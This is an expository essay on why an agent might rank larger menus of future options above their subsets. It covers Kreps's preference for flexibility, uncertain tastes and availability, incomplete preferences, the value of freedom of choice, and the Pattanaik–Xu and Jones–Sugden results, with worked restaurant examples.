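# Preferring larger sets of future options: what justifies it and how little it settles

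## Choosing a menu now and an option later

Monotonicity with respect to set inclusion is a condition on how an agent ranks sets of options from which it will later choose one option. A ranking satisfies the condition if it places every set at least as high as each smaller set inside it. Economists and philosophers care about the condition because many decisions determine which options will be available later. For example, a firm buys machinery before it knows what its customers will order, and a student enrols at a university before settling on a degree. The rationale for the condition is that the agent can do anything with the larger set that it could do with the smaller one, so the larger set ought to be no worse.

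In the standard example, a diner books a restaurant in the morning and orders in the evening, so the booking fixes the list of meals but not the meal. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave a formal theory of this two-stage problem. Suppose the restaurants differ only in what they serve, and not in prices, distance or company. Then the diner has no reason to care about anything but the list, and ranking restaurants amounts to ranking lists of meals. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*, state the general assumption that the agent gets satisfaction only from the final choice and that the earlier act is purely a means to it. This excludes a diner who enjoys the room and so gets something out of the booking itself, a kind of case that Kreps treats separately.

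### Options, menus and rankings

An *option* is one of several mutually exclusive things the agent may finally choose. A *menu*, often called an "opportunity set" in the literature, is a non-empty set of options from which the agent will later choose exactly one. If the only options are steak, chicken and fish, there are seven menus: three with one meal, three with two, and one with all three.

Write A ≽ B for "menu A is at least as good as menu B". If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, then A is strictly better, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B. The ranking is *complete* if at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds for any two menus, so that no pair goes unranked. It is *transitive* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C together imply A ≽ C. A complete and transitive ranking puts all the menus in a single line from best to worst, possibly with ties. The two conditions at issue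 are then:

- *Monotonicity*: if A contains B, then A ≽ B.
- *Strict monotonicity*: if A contains B and the two menus differ, then A ≻ B.

Two menus are *nested* if one contains the other and *non-nested* otherwise. Both conditions apply only to nested menus. A diner whose ranking is monotonic must rank {steak, chicken} at least as high as {steak}, but she may rank {steak} and {chicken, fish} in either order.

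The survey literature sometimes confuses the weak and strict conditions. Kreps's abstract states the weak condition: a set is at least as good as all of its subsets. Barberà and colleagues also define monotonicity weakly in section 4.2 of their survey. In section 4.4, however, they write that a ranking exhibits preference for flexibility if every set is strictly better than each of its proper subsets, and they identify this with the condition from section 4.2. Later in section 4.4, they define strict monotonicity as a separate condition. The confusion is harmless when distinct menus never tie, because the two conditions are then equivalent, and much of section 4.4 concerns such rankings. When ties are possible, the difference matters because some theorems about menus need only the weak condition and others need the strict one. From here on, "monotonicity" without a qualifier means the weak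 condition.

### When the agent knows its tastes

Suppose the diner knows in the morning exactly what she will want in the evening, and knows that the kitchen will have every meal on the menu. She will order the best one, so she can value each restaurant by its best meal alone. This is the *indirect-utility ranking*, in which A ≽ B if and only if the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B, according to the agent's one known preference. If she prefers steak to chicken and chicken to fish, her seven menus fall into three groups. The four menus with steak tie at the top, {chicken} and {chicken, fish} tie below them, and {fish} comes last.

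Kreps gave a condition that picks out exactly this kind of ranking. It is condition 1.2 in his paper, and Barberà and colleagues call it extension robustness:

If A ≽ B, then A ∼ A ∪ B.

Here A ∪ B is the menu containing every option in A and every option in B. Tyson puts the condition more plainly in *Rationalizability of menu preferences*, saying that a person is indifferent between the better of two menus and their union.

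A complete and transitive ranking of menus satisfies condition 1.2 if and only if it is the indirect-utility ranking generated by some ordering of the options. Every indirect-utility ranking satisfies the condition because, if the best option in A is at least as good as everything in B, it is still a best option after the contents of B are added to A, so the menu's value does not change.

For the other direction, we define the agent's preference over options from the single-option menus, so that x is at least as good as y when {x} ≽ {y}. Let x be the best option on a finite menu. For another option y on the menu, {x} ≽ {y}, so condition 1.2 gives {x} ∼ {x, y}. For a further option z, {x} ≽ {z}, hence {x, y} ≽ {z} by transitivity, and condition 1.2 gives {x, y} ∼ {x, y, z}. Adding the remaining options one at a time in the same way shows that the whole menu is exactly as good as {x}, as the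 indirect-utility ranking requires.

Every indirect-utility ranking is monotonic, since adding options to a menu never takes away its best one. The diner ranks {steak, chicken} above {chicken} because she prefers steak to chicken. She ranks it equally with {steak}, and would not pay a penny to keep chicken available. So a monotonic ranking is not evidence that an agent values having options, since an agent that places no value on options for their own sake also satisfies the condition.

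The same agent violates strict monotonicity as soon as there are two options to rank, because it is indifferent between the menu with both and the menu with only the better one. Requiring ≻ instead of ≽ therefore excludes the most ordinary agent in decision theory, one with a single settled taste who cares only about the outcome.

Strictly preferring a menu to each of its parts would be evidence that options matter, as when {steak, chicken} ≻ {steak} and {steak, chicken} ≻ {chicken}. No single known taste produces this pattern, because one of the two meals must be at least as good as the other, and condition 1.2 then implies that this meal alone ties with the pair. Kreps's theory is about monotonic rankings that allow the pattern.

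Condition 1.2 can be hard to test in practice because it requires knowing how the agent ranks A ∪ B, a menu the agent may never face. For example, the bundles a consumer can afford at one set of prices, combined with those she can afford at another, do not generally form a budget at any third set of prices. Tyson avoids this problem with a condition he calls Cover Dominance. If A is strictly better than each of several menus, and those menus between them include every option in D, then A must be strictly better than D. Together with completeness and transitivity, this condition characterises rankings by best option even when the data cover only some of the menus.

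His example is a consumer who starts with one unit of each of two goods and can trade at various prices. Every bundle she can afford when the second good costs twice as much as the first is also affordable either at equal prices or when the second good costs four times as much. Suppose she ranks the budget on which the first good costs twice as much as the second above both the equal-price budget and the four-times budget, but below the budget on which the second good costs twice as much as the first. No fixed taste for bundles can explain this ranking.

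### Who or what makes the final choice

In all of this the agent makes the final choice. Sets of options can also play other roles, and the right ranking can change completely with the role. Barberà and colleagues consider just two options, x and y, with x better than y, and show that six different rankings of {x}, {y} and {x, y} are each defensible, depending on what {x, y} stands for.

A set might stand for a lottery, in which a random device draws the outcome. If x is better than y and both have some chance of being drawn, anyone who maximises expected utility ranks {x, y} strictly between {x} and {y}, whatever the exact chances are. Monotonicity then fails, because adding y to {x} takes probability away from the better outcome. Alternatively, the agent might get everything in the set at once, as in the survey's example of a committee of variable size. Whether {x, y} is better than {x}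 then depends on whether y is a desirable member, and if both candidates are undesirable, a committee of two may well be worse than either alone.

| What happens with the set | Attitude of the agent | Ranking | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses one option | Knows its taste and cares only about the final option | {x} ∼ {x, y} ≻ {y} | Yes |
| The agent chooses one option | Also values freedom of choice, or may change its taste | {x, y} ≻ {x} ≻ {y} | Yes |
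| The agent chooses one option | Ranks by freedom of choice alone | {x, y} ≻ {x} ∼ {y} | Yes |
| A random device draws one option | Maximises expected utility | {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} | No |
| A random device draws one option | Looks only at the worst case | {x} ≻ {x, y} ∼ {y} | No |
| A random device draws one option | Looks only at the best case | {x} ∼ {x, y} ≻ {y} | Yes |
| The agent gets every item | Wants both x and y | {x, y} ≻ {x} ≻ {y} | Yes |
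| The agent gets every item | Wants x but not y | {x} ≻ {x, y} ≻ {y} | No |
| The agent gets every item | Wants neither | {x} ≻ {y} ≻ {x, y} | No |

Several rankings occur more than once in the table, so the ranking alone is not enough to identify what the sets stand for. For example, a gambler who looks only at the best possible prize ranks the three sets exactly as the diner with a settled taste does. Whether monotonicity is reasonable therefore depends on who or what picks from the set. An argument against adding y to a lottery does not carry over to a menu, because the agent can decline y. From here on, the agent itself chooses exactly one option from the set.

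### Where the idea came from

Economists wrote about flexibility well before anyone had a theory of menus. Hart (1937), in *Anticipations, Business Planning, and the Cycle*, argued that uncertainty leads firms to keep their plans flexible, and that uncertainty in the capital market leads them to stay liquid. He later wrote a book on planning under uncertainty, *Anticipations, uncertainty, and dynamic planning* (1940).

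Tjalling Koopmans, an economist at Yale, credited Hart and tried to build the idea into preferences themselves. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, a discussion paper printed in 1964, treated the subject in general terms and stressed how complicated it becomes with several periods and several kinds of decision. In a remark recorded in the conference volume *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described a decision maker who gives up some present satisfaction "in order to leave open more doors in the future". He had in mind a planner who builds equipment that can serve many kinds of production, even though it would not be the most economical choice if the planner already knew what the economy would produce. He said his own earlier speculations "did not carry very far", and he thought the idea was difficult to formalise.

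Goldman, and also Jones and Ostroy, used flexibility in monetary theory to explain why liquidity makes money useful to hold. Kreps got further than Koopmans with the formal problem, largely by simplifying it. He kept only two periods, with no decisions after the second, so that a present act is just a set of later options. He could then ask which rankings of sets look as if they came from an agent unsure of its future tastes.

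Since then, the literature on menu choice has taken a preference for flexibility as a sign that the agent anticipates uncertain future tastes, as Ahn and Sarver (2013) note. Some writers on freedom give a different reason for preferring more options. They hold that being able to choose is valuable in itself, even for a person who already knows what she will pick. Writers also disagree about whether more options are always better. Gul and Pesendorfer use Kreps's menus to model people whose later choices may go against what they now want. Their theory rules out a preference for flexibility, and such a person can have good reason to remove an option in advance.

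The diner's seven menus form 21 pairs. In 12 of them, one menu contains the other, so monotonicity applies. Even someone who fully accepts monotonicity could prefer either menu in any one of the other nine pairs.

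## More options because future tastes or needs are uncertain

A diner who books a table in the morning may not know what she will want to eat in the evening. If the restaurant serves both steak and chicken, she can put off the decision until she knows. Economists most often defend monotonicity on this ground. On this defence, an extra option is useful only because the agent may later want it, so options need not have any value of their own.

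Koopmans wanted to describe an economic planner whose ranking allows for "the possibility of its own revision at a later time", and he thought this had practical importance for longer-range planning. In his growth study in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described his 1962 paper as an attempt to express "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". Those future preferences might concern different goods at the same date, or the same goods spread differently over time. For example, a planner could be unsure whether the country will want machines or housing in ten years, and how long it will be willing to wait for either.

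Kreps applied the idea to menus. He explained a strict preference for a menu of two options over a menu of either one alone as if the agent were "uncertain about future tastes". The strongest form of the argument is that someone who will learn more before the final choice loses nothing by keeping an option and may lose a lot by discarding it.

### The expected value of the best option

Call each preference that the agent may turn out to have a *taste state*. Let π(s) be the probability of state s, and let U(z, s) be the utility of option z in that state. The value of menu A is then

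v(A) = Σₛ π(s) · max { U(z, s) : z in A }.

To use the formula, take one state at a time, find the best option on the menu in that state, and multiply its utility by the probability of the state. The sum of these products is the value of the menu. This is the *taste-uncertainty representation*. Kreps's theorem identifies the rankings that fit it, and a proof that all of them are monotonic takes two lines:

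1. If A contains B, the best option in A is at least as good as the best option in B in every state, because everything in B is also in A.
2. Multiplying by π(s), which is never negative, and adding over the states gives v(A) ≥ v(B).

The proof works for any probabilities and utilities, so the agent does not have to estimate them to know that the larger menu is no worse.

Suppose the diner will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, and gets a utility of 1 from the meal she wants and 0 from the other. A menu with only steak is worth 0.9 to her, and a menu with only chicken is worth 0.1. A menu with both is worth 1, because she can always order the meal she wants. She therefore strictly prefers the menu with both to each of the single-meal menus, which a diner with one known taste never does.

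The gain depends on her learning her mood before she orders. If she had to order when she booked, she would have to pick one meal for both moods. She would pick steak, worth 0.9 on average, and chicken on the menu would add nothing. The extra 0.1 is the value to her of ordering after she knows what she wants.

Now add fish, which she would find tolerable in either mood, with a utility of 0.4.

| Menu | Best option's utility if she wants steak (probability 0.9) | Best option's utility if she wants chicken (probability 0.1) | Value |
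|---|---|---|---|
| {steak} | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| {chicken} | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| {fish} | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| {steak, chicken} | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| {steak, fish} | 1 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| {chicken, fish} | 0.4 | 1 | 0.46 |
| {steak, chicken, fish} | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

On its own, fish is worth four times as much as chicken. It adds 0.04 to a menu with only steak, because she would order it on the evenings when she does not want steak. But if the menu already has both steak and chicken, she would not order fish in any state, so adding it does not change the menu's value and strict monotonicity fails.

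An extra option raises the value of a menu only if, in some state with positive probability, it is strictly better than everything already there. For strict monotonicity to hold over all menus, every option must be the single best of all the options in at least one such state. If an option never is, removing it from the full menu does not lower the menu's value. So uncertainty about tastes supports weak monotonicity quite generally, but supports strict monotonicity only for an agent who might want each option above all the others.

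### Taste, facts and availability

The diner's mood at one meal can also be related to her mood at the next. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* models a consumer who must decide how much to save while uncertain about her future taste for immediate consumption. In one version of the model, her beliefs about her next taste can depend on her current one, so she may value flexibility more in some periods than in others.

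An agent can also want more options because it is uncertain about facts, even if its aims and tastes are settled. Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, gives the example of someone choosing between sunscreen and an umbrella. Sunscreen is more useful if the sun shines and the umbrella is more useful if it rains, so having both is better than having either alone. The same formula applies, with the weather as the state.

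The argument is easier to check when the traveller is uncertain about facts than when she is uncertain about her future moods, because evidence about facts is easier to get. A weather forecast gives her outside evidence about the probabilities, and if she fully trusts it, she has no use for the second item. The two kinds of uncertainty can overlap, as when a hot day makes a diner more likely to want salad.

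In another kind of case, the agent knows exactly what she wants and is unsure whether she will be able to get it. Barberà and colleagues mention this alongside changes of preference as a reason to rank {x, y} above {x}. Suppose steak is worth 1 to the diner, chicken 0.6, and going without dinner 0. Suppose too that the kitchen has each dish with probability 0.9, independently of the other. A menu with only steak is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With both on the menu there are three possibilities:

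- The kitchen has steak, with probability 0.9. She orders it and gets 1.
- The kitchen has run out of steak but has chicken, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. She orders chicken and gets 0.6.
- The kitchen has run out of both, with probability 0.01. She gets nothing.

The menu is worth 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.6 = 0.954. Chicken adds 0.054, even though she prefers steak every evening of the year.

This supports strict monotonicity more strongly than uncertain tastes do. A soup worth only 0.3, also available with probability 0.9, would add 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0027, because there is a small chance that the kitchen has only soup. If every dish is better than no dinner, and each might or might not be available, independently of the others, then every addition to a menu raises its value.

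A backup is worth most when it is available on the evenings the favourite is missing. If steak and chicken come from one supplier and always run out together, chicken adds nothing and the pair is worth 0.9. If they never run out on the same evening, the pair is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96.

Barberà and Grodal (2003), in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, studied this kind of uncertainty in general. Their agent assigns a fixed utility to each option and a probability to each set of options that might survive until the final choice, then ranks menus by the expected utility of the best surviving option. They proved that this account can explain any total ordering of menus that respects set inclusion, and they describe the result as essentially Kreps's under another interpretation.

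The account allows so much freedom in ranking menus that the two dishes that are best alone can make the worst pair. Suppose all three dishes are worth 1 to the diner, so a menu's value is the chance that the kitchen has at least one dish on it. On 45 per cent of evenings the kitchen has only steak and chicken, on 20 per cent only steak and fish, on 20 per cent only fish, on 10 per cent only chicken, and on 5 per cent only steak. Steak alone is then worth 0.7, chicken 0.55 and fish 0.4, but {chicken, fish} is worth 0.95, {steak, fish} 0.9 and {steak, chicken} 0.8.

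Someone who saw only this ranking might conclude that the diner likes steak best, when she likes all three equally. Barberà and Grodal point out that an observer cannot learn anything about the agent's utilities without restricting the survival probabilities.

They then assume that options survive independently, which rules out many rankings, including the one above. Let x be the dish she likes best, and let p be the chance that the kitchen has it. She orders another dish y only when x has run out, so adding y to {x} raises the menu's value by (1 − p) times the value of {y}. The two pairs that contain x must therefore be ranked in the same order as the other two dishes on their own, or tie if x never runs out. In the example, the order is reversed whichever dish is x.

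### Preferences that are still incomplete

In all these cases the diner can rank the dishes once she knows the state. She might instead be unable to rank two dishes in the morning but expect to decide by evening, and keeping both on the menu seems reasonable then too. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study an agent who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." They find that, under the usual independence and continuity assumptions, such an agent must show a preference for flexibility if she is even slightly indecisive.

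Koida argues that indecision and the desire for flexibility have the same source. His agent has a complete ranking of menus and a ranking of options that may be incomplete. The agent counts one option as at least as good as another only if it is ranked that way under every utility function in a certain set. It is undecided between sunscreen and an umbrella because sunscreen is better under the utility function for sunny days and an umbrella is better under the one for rainy days. Koida then assumes that adding an option strictly improves a menu exactly when the menu does not already dominate that option. Under this assumption and some standard conditions, the set of utility functions behind the agent's indecision is the same as the set of taste states behind its ranking of menus.

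A menu dominates an option, in his sense, if some lottery over the menu's contents is at least as good as the option under every utility function in the set. The fish in the table shows why he needs lotteries. The diner would rather have fish than steak when she is in the mood for chicken, and fish than chicken when she is in the mood for steak, so she cannot rank fish below either. But tossing a coin between steak and chicken gives her an expected utility of 0.5 in either mood, while fish gives her 0.4. Steak and chicken together therefore dominate fish, although neither does so alone.

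Koida's result connects two kinds of behaviour, but it does not independently support monotonicity. His assumption about when an option improves a menu already implies monotonicity, because it rules out options that make a menu worse. The result explains where a preference for flexibility might come from in an agent who never prefers the smaller menu.

The diner's reason for keeping both options also depends on whether her indecision might go away. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) uses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is *tentative* when the agent has not yet ranked two options but may do so with more thought or information, and *assertive* when the agent holds that nobody can rank them. If the diner's indecision is tentative, she has reason to prefer {x, y} to both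 {x} and {y}. If it is assertive, waiting will not help her, because she will be no better able to choose in the evening than in the morning.

In their model she is then worse off with both options than with either alone, because it is unpleasant to face a choice she can't resolve. Their extreme case is the prisoner in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom the Nazis force to choose which of her two children will die. They trace Pejsachowicz and Toussaert's result, that indecision leads to a preference for flexibility, to the assumption that the indecision will eventually lift. This seems right, and it applies beyond incomplete preferences. The diner who had to order in the morning gained nothing from having chicken on the menu, because she didn't know until later what she would feel like eating.

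Arlegi and colleagues also say that an extra option is valuable only if it is best in some future state, but their formal rule requires less. When all indecision is tentative, the rule counts an option as an improvement if, in pairwise comparisons, nothing already on the menu is definitely better. Fish passes this test against steak and chicken, yet the diner never orders it. An agent that has only pairwise comparisons may therefore keep options it will never use.

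Kraus and Sagi connect incomplete preferences with flexibility in choices over time. When the agent can completely order its future decisions, their theory reduces to standard recursive utility, which calculates a plan's value from what it gives now and the value of what follows.

### What the argument assumes

The two-line proof makes three assumptions that are easy to overlook.

The argument assumes that an unused option does not make the agent worse off. Suppose the restaurant with both dishes is further away, and the walk lowers the diner's utility by 0.12. The pair is then worth 0.88 to her, and the steakhouse next door, at 0.9, is the better booking. This does not refute monotonicity, which compares menus that differ only in what they contain, but it limits what follows from it. Koopmans's planner has the same problem with versatile equipment. Monotonicity does not imply that he should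 buy it, because the specialised plant offers something that the flexible one does not, which is cheaper output of one good. He needs the formula, with actual probabilities and utilities, to work out how much the flexibility is worth. The effort of thinking about more options is another drawback, and an agent cannot always avoid it by ignoring them.

The formula also assumes that the menu does not affect the agent's tastes, so the utility of steak depends on the state and not on what else the kitchen serves. Suppose steak gives the diner a utility of 1 when it is the only dish, but only 0.8 when she can see other people eating chicken. The pair is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, less than steak alone. The first line of the proof fails because steak is worth less on the larger menu.

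Finally, whoever makes the later choice must maximise the same utility that the agent uses to value the menu now. Suppose the diner thinks in the morning that steak would be better for her whatever her mood, with steak worth 1 and chicken worth 0, but knows that one evening in ten she will order chicken if she can. By her morning standard, {steak} is worth 1 and {steak, chicken} is worth 0.9. Her orders and their probabilities are the same as before, and the only change is that she no longer endorses the taste that will govern her choice. Temptation is the best-known example.

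In *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, Witsenhausen (1974) argues that political, psychological and sociological changes may make future preferences incompatible with present ones, and that it is then unclear what it means to optimise in long-range planning. Planners usually assume that current preferences will last forever. Witsenhausen treats this as an approximation to a different problem, in which a good plan serves future preferences that nobody yet knows exactly. The argument for flexibility applies only if we judge plans by those future preferences, or at least if the agent is content to be guided by whatever it comes to want. A planner who thinks that later generations will want the wrong things has no such reason to keep those generations' options open.

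### Is uncertainty a reason or a redescription?

The "as if" in Kreps's theorem means that it only describes behaviour. It does not show that the diner has any taste states in mind, or that she works out an expected value before she books. For someone who wants flexibility, the advice that fits his account is to do the calculation deliberately, by listing the tastes she might turn out to have, judging how likely each is and what each option would then be worth to her, and ranking the menus by the formula.

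One answer is that citing the diner's uncertain tastes only redescribes her preference for having chicken on the menu, without explaining it. If a theorist can find suitable states for a wide range of rankings, finding them does little to explain why an agent ranks menus as it does. Barberà and Grodal's result adds to the problem, since the same ranking can come from uncertain tastes or from known tastes and an unreliable kitchen. The formula may also fit an agent who simply likes having a choice. Arlegi and colleagues report that rankings proposed as measures of the intrinsic value of freedom can plausibly be reinterpreted as preferences for flexibility.

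The other answer is that people really are uncertain about what they will want, and often have evidence about it. The diner may remember evenings when she booked a steakhouse and wished for something else. If that memory is why she now books elsewhere, her uncertainty came before the preference and explains it. The theorem can't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

People often want flexibility against things they cannot list, which is a difficulty for this answer. *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring 1999) allows for this by treating uncertainty about future preferences as implicit, reflecting unforeseen contingencies that the agent anticipates but cannot spell out. Such an agent cannot follow the advice to write down its taste states. It can still accept weak monotonicity, because the proof does not depend on particular probabilities or utilities. But it is harder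 to say how much the agent should give up to keep an option open, because it cannot list the occasions when it would use that option.

Ahn and Sarver make the question partly testable by comparing the tastes an agent anticipates when choosing a menu with the agent's later choices from it. They can identify, for example, when an agent has completely overlooked a taste that later affects its choice. Suppose the diner regularly pays extra for restaurants that serve chicken as well as steak. If she orders chicken about one evening in ten, her orders support the explanation that she pays extra because she is uncertain what she will want. If both dishes are always available and she orders steak every evening for years, either she misjudges her tastes or she wants chicken on the menu for some reason other than that she might order it.

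## More options because freedom of choice has value in itself

A diner who orders steak every evening may still want chicken on the menu because she values being free to order it. The indirect-utility ranking leaves out this reason. As Sen pointed out in *Freedom of Choice* (1987), a consumer is no worse off on that ranking if she loses every bundle she could have bought except the one she wanted most.

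Someone who thinks that freedom of choice has *intrinsic* value, meaning value apart from anything it leads to, will disagree. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, describes a person who can choose whether to buy insurance and will buy it. If her freedom of choice has intrinsic value, then, other things being equal, she is better off than someone who has to buy the same insurance. Likewise, {steak, chicken} ≻ {steak} for the diner, even though she will eat steak either way.

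Sen warns against confusing how much freedom a person has with how much it matters to her. Losing options she did not want may do her no harm, but that does not mean she is as free as before. Monotonicity is a condition on what an agent prefers, so showing that a larger menu gives her more freedom supports it only if she has some reason to want that freedom.

### Reasons for valuing the freedom to choose

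Besides getting a better final option and keeping options open for uncertain tastes, Barberà and colleagues list three reasons for valuing freedom:

- John Stuart Mill thought that a diverse society is good, and that letting people choose for themselves is an effective way to get one.
- Mill also thought that people develop their faculties by making choices.
- Robert Nozick held that people give meaning to their lives by shaping them according to an overall plan, which they can do only if they make their own choices.

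Both of Mill's reasons are instrumental, because they treat freedom as a means to something else. If a government could get an equally diverse society by assigning careers by lot, the argument from diversity would give it no reason to let people choose. That argument also concerns what is good for society, so it does not explain why the diner herself would pay for chicken. The argument about faculties applies only to choices that take some thought, unlike Robert Sugden's example of choosing between a good apple and a rotten one.

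Nozick's reason is the only one on the survey's list that treats freedom as valuable in itself. On his view, someone who follows another person's plan is missing something, even if she would have chosen the same plan herself. This is more convincing when the plan is for her career than when it is for her dinner.

Sen finds the same division within both political camps. Milton Friedman defended free markets mainly for their results, while James Buchanan thought democratic procedures had no general instrumental defence. Among socialists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual choice by its effect on how resources are allocated, whereas Karl Marx valued it for its own sake.

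Evren and Minardi (2011), in *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish*, model a case in which an option matters even though the agent never takes it. Suppose one person has $100 and gives $30 to charity when she could have kept it all, while another has $100 and is taxed $30 for the same charity. The money ends up in the same places, but only the donor gets the satisfaction of having given. In the model, this satisfaction can grow with the amount a person could have kept but didn't, which is $30 for the donor and nothing for the taxpayer. Being able to keep everything therefore improves the donor's set of options.

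It is debatable whether this makes freedom intrinsically valuable. An economist could count the donor's satisfaction as part of the outcome, and the selfish option would then be valuable only because it makes giving more satisfying.

A menu also doesn't show why an option is missing, which many people care about. Barberà and colleagues mention a man who cannot become a footballer, either because he lacks the physical ability or because the state has barred black players. His menu of careers is the same in both cases, so no ranking of menus can reflect that the ban is a greater loss of freedom.

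### Counting options

The simplest way to rank menus by freedom is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave no alternative:

- *Indifference between single-option menus*: {x} ∼ {y} for any two options, because neither menu leaves the agent anything to choose.
- *Two options are better than one*: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different.
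- *Strong independence*: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the *cardinality ranking*, in which A ≽ B if and only if A has at least as many options as B. The theorem does not assume that the ranking is complete, because completeness follows from the axioms.

The first half of the proof shows that menus of the same size tie. Take {steak, chicken} and {fish, soup}. By the first axiom, {chicken} ∼ {fish}, and adding steak to both gives {steak, chicken} ∼ {steak, fish}. Similarly, {steak} ∼ {soup}, and adding fish to both gives {steak, fish} ∼ {fish, soup}. By transitivity, {steak, chicken} ∼ {fish, soup}.

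The argument extends to larger menus one size at a time. Suppose all menus with n options tie, and let A and B be menus with n + 1 options each.

1. If A and B share an option, take it out of both. What remains of each has n options, so the two remainders tie. By strong independence they still tie when we put the shared option back.
2. If A and B share nothing, swap one option in B for one from A, and call the result C. Now C shares an option with A and at least one with B. By step 1 it ties with both, so A ∼ B by transitivity.

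The second half shows that a menu with more options is strictly better. Suppose A has more options than B, and let F be a menu inside A with as many options as B, so that F ∼ B. Let f be an option in F, and g an option in A but not in F. By the second axiom {f, g} ≻ {f}, and adding the rest of F to both sides gives F ∪ {g} ≻ F. Adding the remaining options of A one at a time improves the menu at each step in the same way, so A ≻ F. Since F ∼ B, it follows that A ≻ B.

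Most of the ranking depends on strong independence. The other two axioms alone put every two-option menu above every single-option menu and go no further. They would even allow {steak, chicken, fish} to rank last, below {fish}.

Among complete and transitive rankings, the first and third axioms leave just three possibilities: more options are better, fewer options are better, or all menus tie. The second axiom only rules out the last two.

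Indifference between single-option menus makes every option count equally. Without it, we could give each option its own positive weight and rank menus by their total weight, as in an example in Puppe and Xu's *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*. With weights of 5 for steak, 2 for chicken and 1 for fish, a menu of only steak would rank above a menu of chicken and fish.

Strong independence is also hard to defend. The diner with uncertain tastes ranks {steak, fish} above {steak}, but ranks the two menus equally once we add chicken to both, which strong independence rules out. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, observe that an option's contribution typically depends on what is already on the menu, and they doubt that such conditions help much in ranking opportunities. They accept weak monotonicity as the least controversial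 assumption in the field, but reject strict monotonicity as a general principle.

Pattanaik and Xu called ranking menus by counting their options a "naive principle" and did not recommend it, so their theorem is better read as a warning about the axioms. Counting also gives no useful answer when menus are infinite, as a consumer's budget set typically is. They later considered ranking such menus by volume.

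### Walking home and hopping home

Amartya Sen objected that we cannot judge freedom without considering preferences. In the example that Barberà and colleagues quote, he wants to go home from the office. In one case he may only walk, and in the other he may only hop on one leg. Each case gives him one option, so the two offer equal freedom under Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom. Sen thinks it absurd that he has as much effective freedom when he has to hop. A similar argument applies to the second axiom, because being allowed to hop as well makes him no freer if he can already walk.

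Gekker notes that most writers have kept the second axiom in some form. It seems reasonable to Gekker for measuring how much choice a menu offers, but less so for finding out how the agent values the menu. The same distinction can be applied to Sen's example. A person who can only hop and a person who can only walk have equally little choice, so the first axiom still holds as a claim about the amount of choice. But then the theorem is about a quantity that the agent may have no reason to want, so it does not support monotonicity as a condition on preferences.

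Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, had already found a way to take account of preferences without relying on the agent's own. They consider all the preferences that a reasonable person might have in the agent's position. An option is *significant* in a menu if at least one of these preferences ranks it strictly above everything else there. They then propose two principles:

- Adding an option that is significant in the enlarged menu makes the menu strictly better.
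- Adding an option that is not significant in the enlarged menu leaves it exactly as good as before.

Together these imply monotonicity, since every addition either improves the menu or makes no difference. No reasonable person would rather hop than walk, so adding hopping to {walk} makes no difference. But a reasonable person might prefer chicken to steak, so adding chicken to {steak} improves the menu, even for a diner who is certain to order steak.

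The reasonable preferences here play the same formal role as taste states did earlier, except that a preference can count even if the agent will certainly never have it. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, commenting on work by the economist Clemens Puppe, say that in a whole body of literature the main reason for valuing freedom is that people don't know what they will later prefer. If they are right, the theory of freedom in that literature is instrumental. The appeal to reasonable people avoids this, but it requires a way to decide who is reasonable, and Jones and Sugden take the set of reasonable preferences as given.

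### The Jones–Sugden impossibility

Jones and Sugden also accepted indifference between single-option menus, and found that it contradicts their two principles. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Then:

1. {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant.
2. {hop} ∼ {walk}, because each menu has only one option.
3. {walk} ∼ {walk, hop}, because hopping is not significant.

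By transitivity, {walk, hop} would be strictly better than itself. So no transitive ranking satisfies all three principles if there is even one pair of options that all reasonable people rank in the same strict order.

Sen's example suggests giving up indifference between single-option menus. Barberà and colleagues describe a rule of James Foster's that does this. A menu's score is the number of different options contained in all the menus from which no reasonable person could do better than from the menu being scored. Suppose walking and hopping are the only options, and all reasonable people prefer walking. Then {walk} and {walk, hop} both score 2 and {hop} scores 1, so {walk} ranks above {hop}, and adding hopping to {walk} doesn't raise its score. If cycling is also an option, and reasonable people disagree about walking and cycling but prefer both to hopping, then {walk} and {cycle} score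 2 each, and {walk, cycle} scores 3.

Someone who accepts Mill's argument about faculties should give up a different principle, monotonicity, which says that adding a significant option improves a menu. Gustafsson retells Sugden's example of a patient choosing between two versions of a dental operation, who has to weigh the pain of one against the side effects of the other. If the dentist then offers a version with neither, everyone prefers it, so it is significant and should improve the menu. But the patient no longer has anything to think about. Sugden argues that adding an obviously better option can leave less scope for significant choice. If we value menus for the exercise they give our faculties, the larger menu is worse and monotonicity fails.

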